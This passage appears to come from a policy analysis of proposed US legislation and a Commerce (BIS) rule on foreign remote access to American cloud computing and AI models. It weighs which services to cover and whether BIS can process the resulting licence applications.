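Congress could settle some of these choices in the Remote Access Security Act. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a 2026 brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares three kinds of cloud service. The Senate's text covers only the rental of basic computing infrastructure. IAPS would add managed platforms, where the provider also runs the software for building models, because a restricted developer could train a model there just as well. If platforms were left out, a targeted customer could replace its lost compute without changing providers.

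IAPS would limit the Act to items on the Commerce Control List, which names the goods and technology that need the closest control. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes the broader House version as covering remote access to anything subject to the export regulations.

The House text also appears to cover finished software that customers use over the internet, including American AI models. IAPS does not reject this, but it wants Congress to set careful limits. It argues that a clear law could stop the government from relying on powers that are poorly suited to models. The letter that made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026 drew on rules about military-intelligence users and left unclear whether using a model over the internet counted as an export.

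Clearer limits would help foreign customers judge what they might lose. Even with clearer limits, a law would displace fewer customers it does not target if it covered infrastructure and managed platforms but not models, because models are easier to replace than training clusters.

The November rule also lets BIS tell individual companies that they need a licence for particular buyers or destinations, as WilmerHale note. If BIS uses this power against a few suspicious data centres, it will be one of the narrowest tools available. But the Anthropic letter was a similar kind of measure, and it applied to every foreigner in the world.

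### Can BIS handle the licences?

According to ChinaTalk, BIS expects about a hundred extra applications a year, or about two a week. An agency that licenses exports for the whole American economy should be able to handle that if the cases are routine.

Many applications will not be simple to review, because officials may have to trace the owners of several large tenants in different countries for a single application. The work will also arrive unevenly, because existing providers face the February deadline. If 60 of the first year's 100 applications came in during the 90-day grace period, BIS would receive nearly five a week.

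The rule gives no criteria for approving remote access, so officials will have to make policy case by case, and applicants cannot predict the result. BIS must also apply a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS's recent record is not encouraging either, since it returned ByteDance's and Alibaba's applications for their own overseas data centres without acting on them.

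If the estimate covers the whole rule, including the five-country requirement, BIS must expect many operators not to apply. Some will drop their Chinese tenants, which is what the rule is for. Others may give up on expanding or wait for an American company to expand in their place.

A slow decision on a data centre used mainly by Chinese developers has much the same effect as a refusal, and supporters of the rule may not mind. The same delay for a Malaysian neocloud that serves local businesses has no such benefit and might lead it to buy from Huawei instead. BIS could reduce that risk by publishing its criteria and deciding quickly on operators that can show they have no restricted customers. This would give Chinese developers no extra compute, as long as BIS kept checking whom the operators served after the chips arrived.
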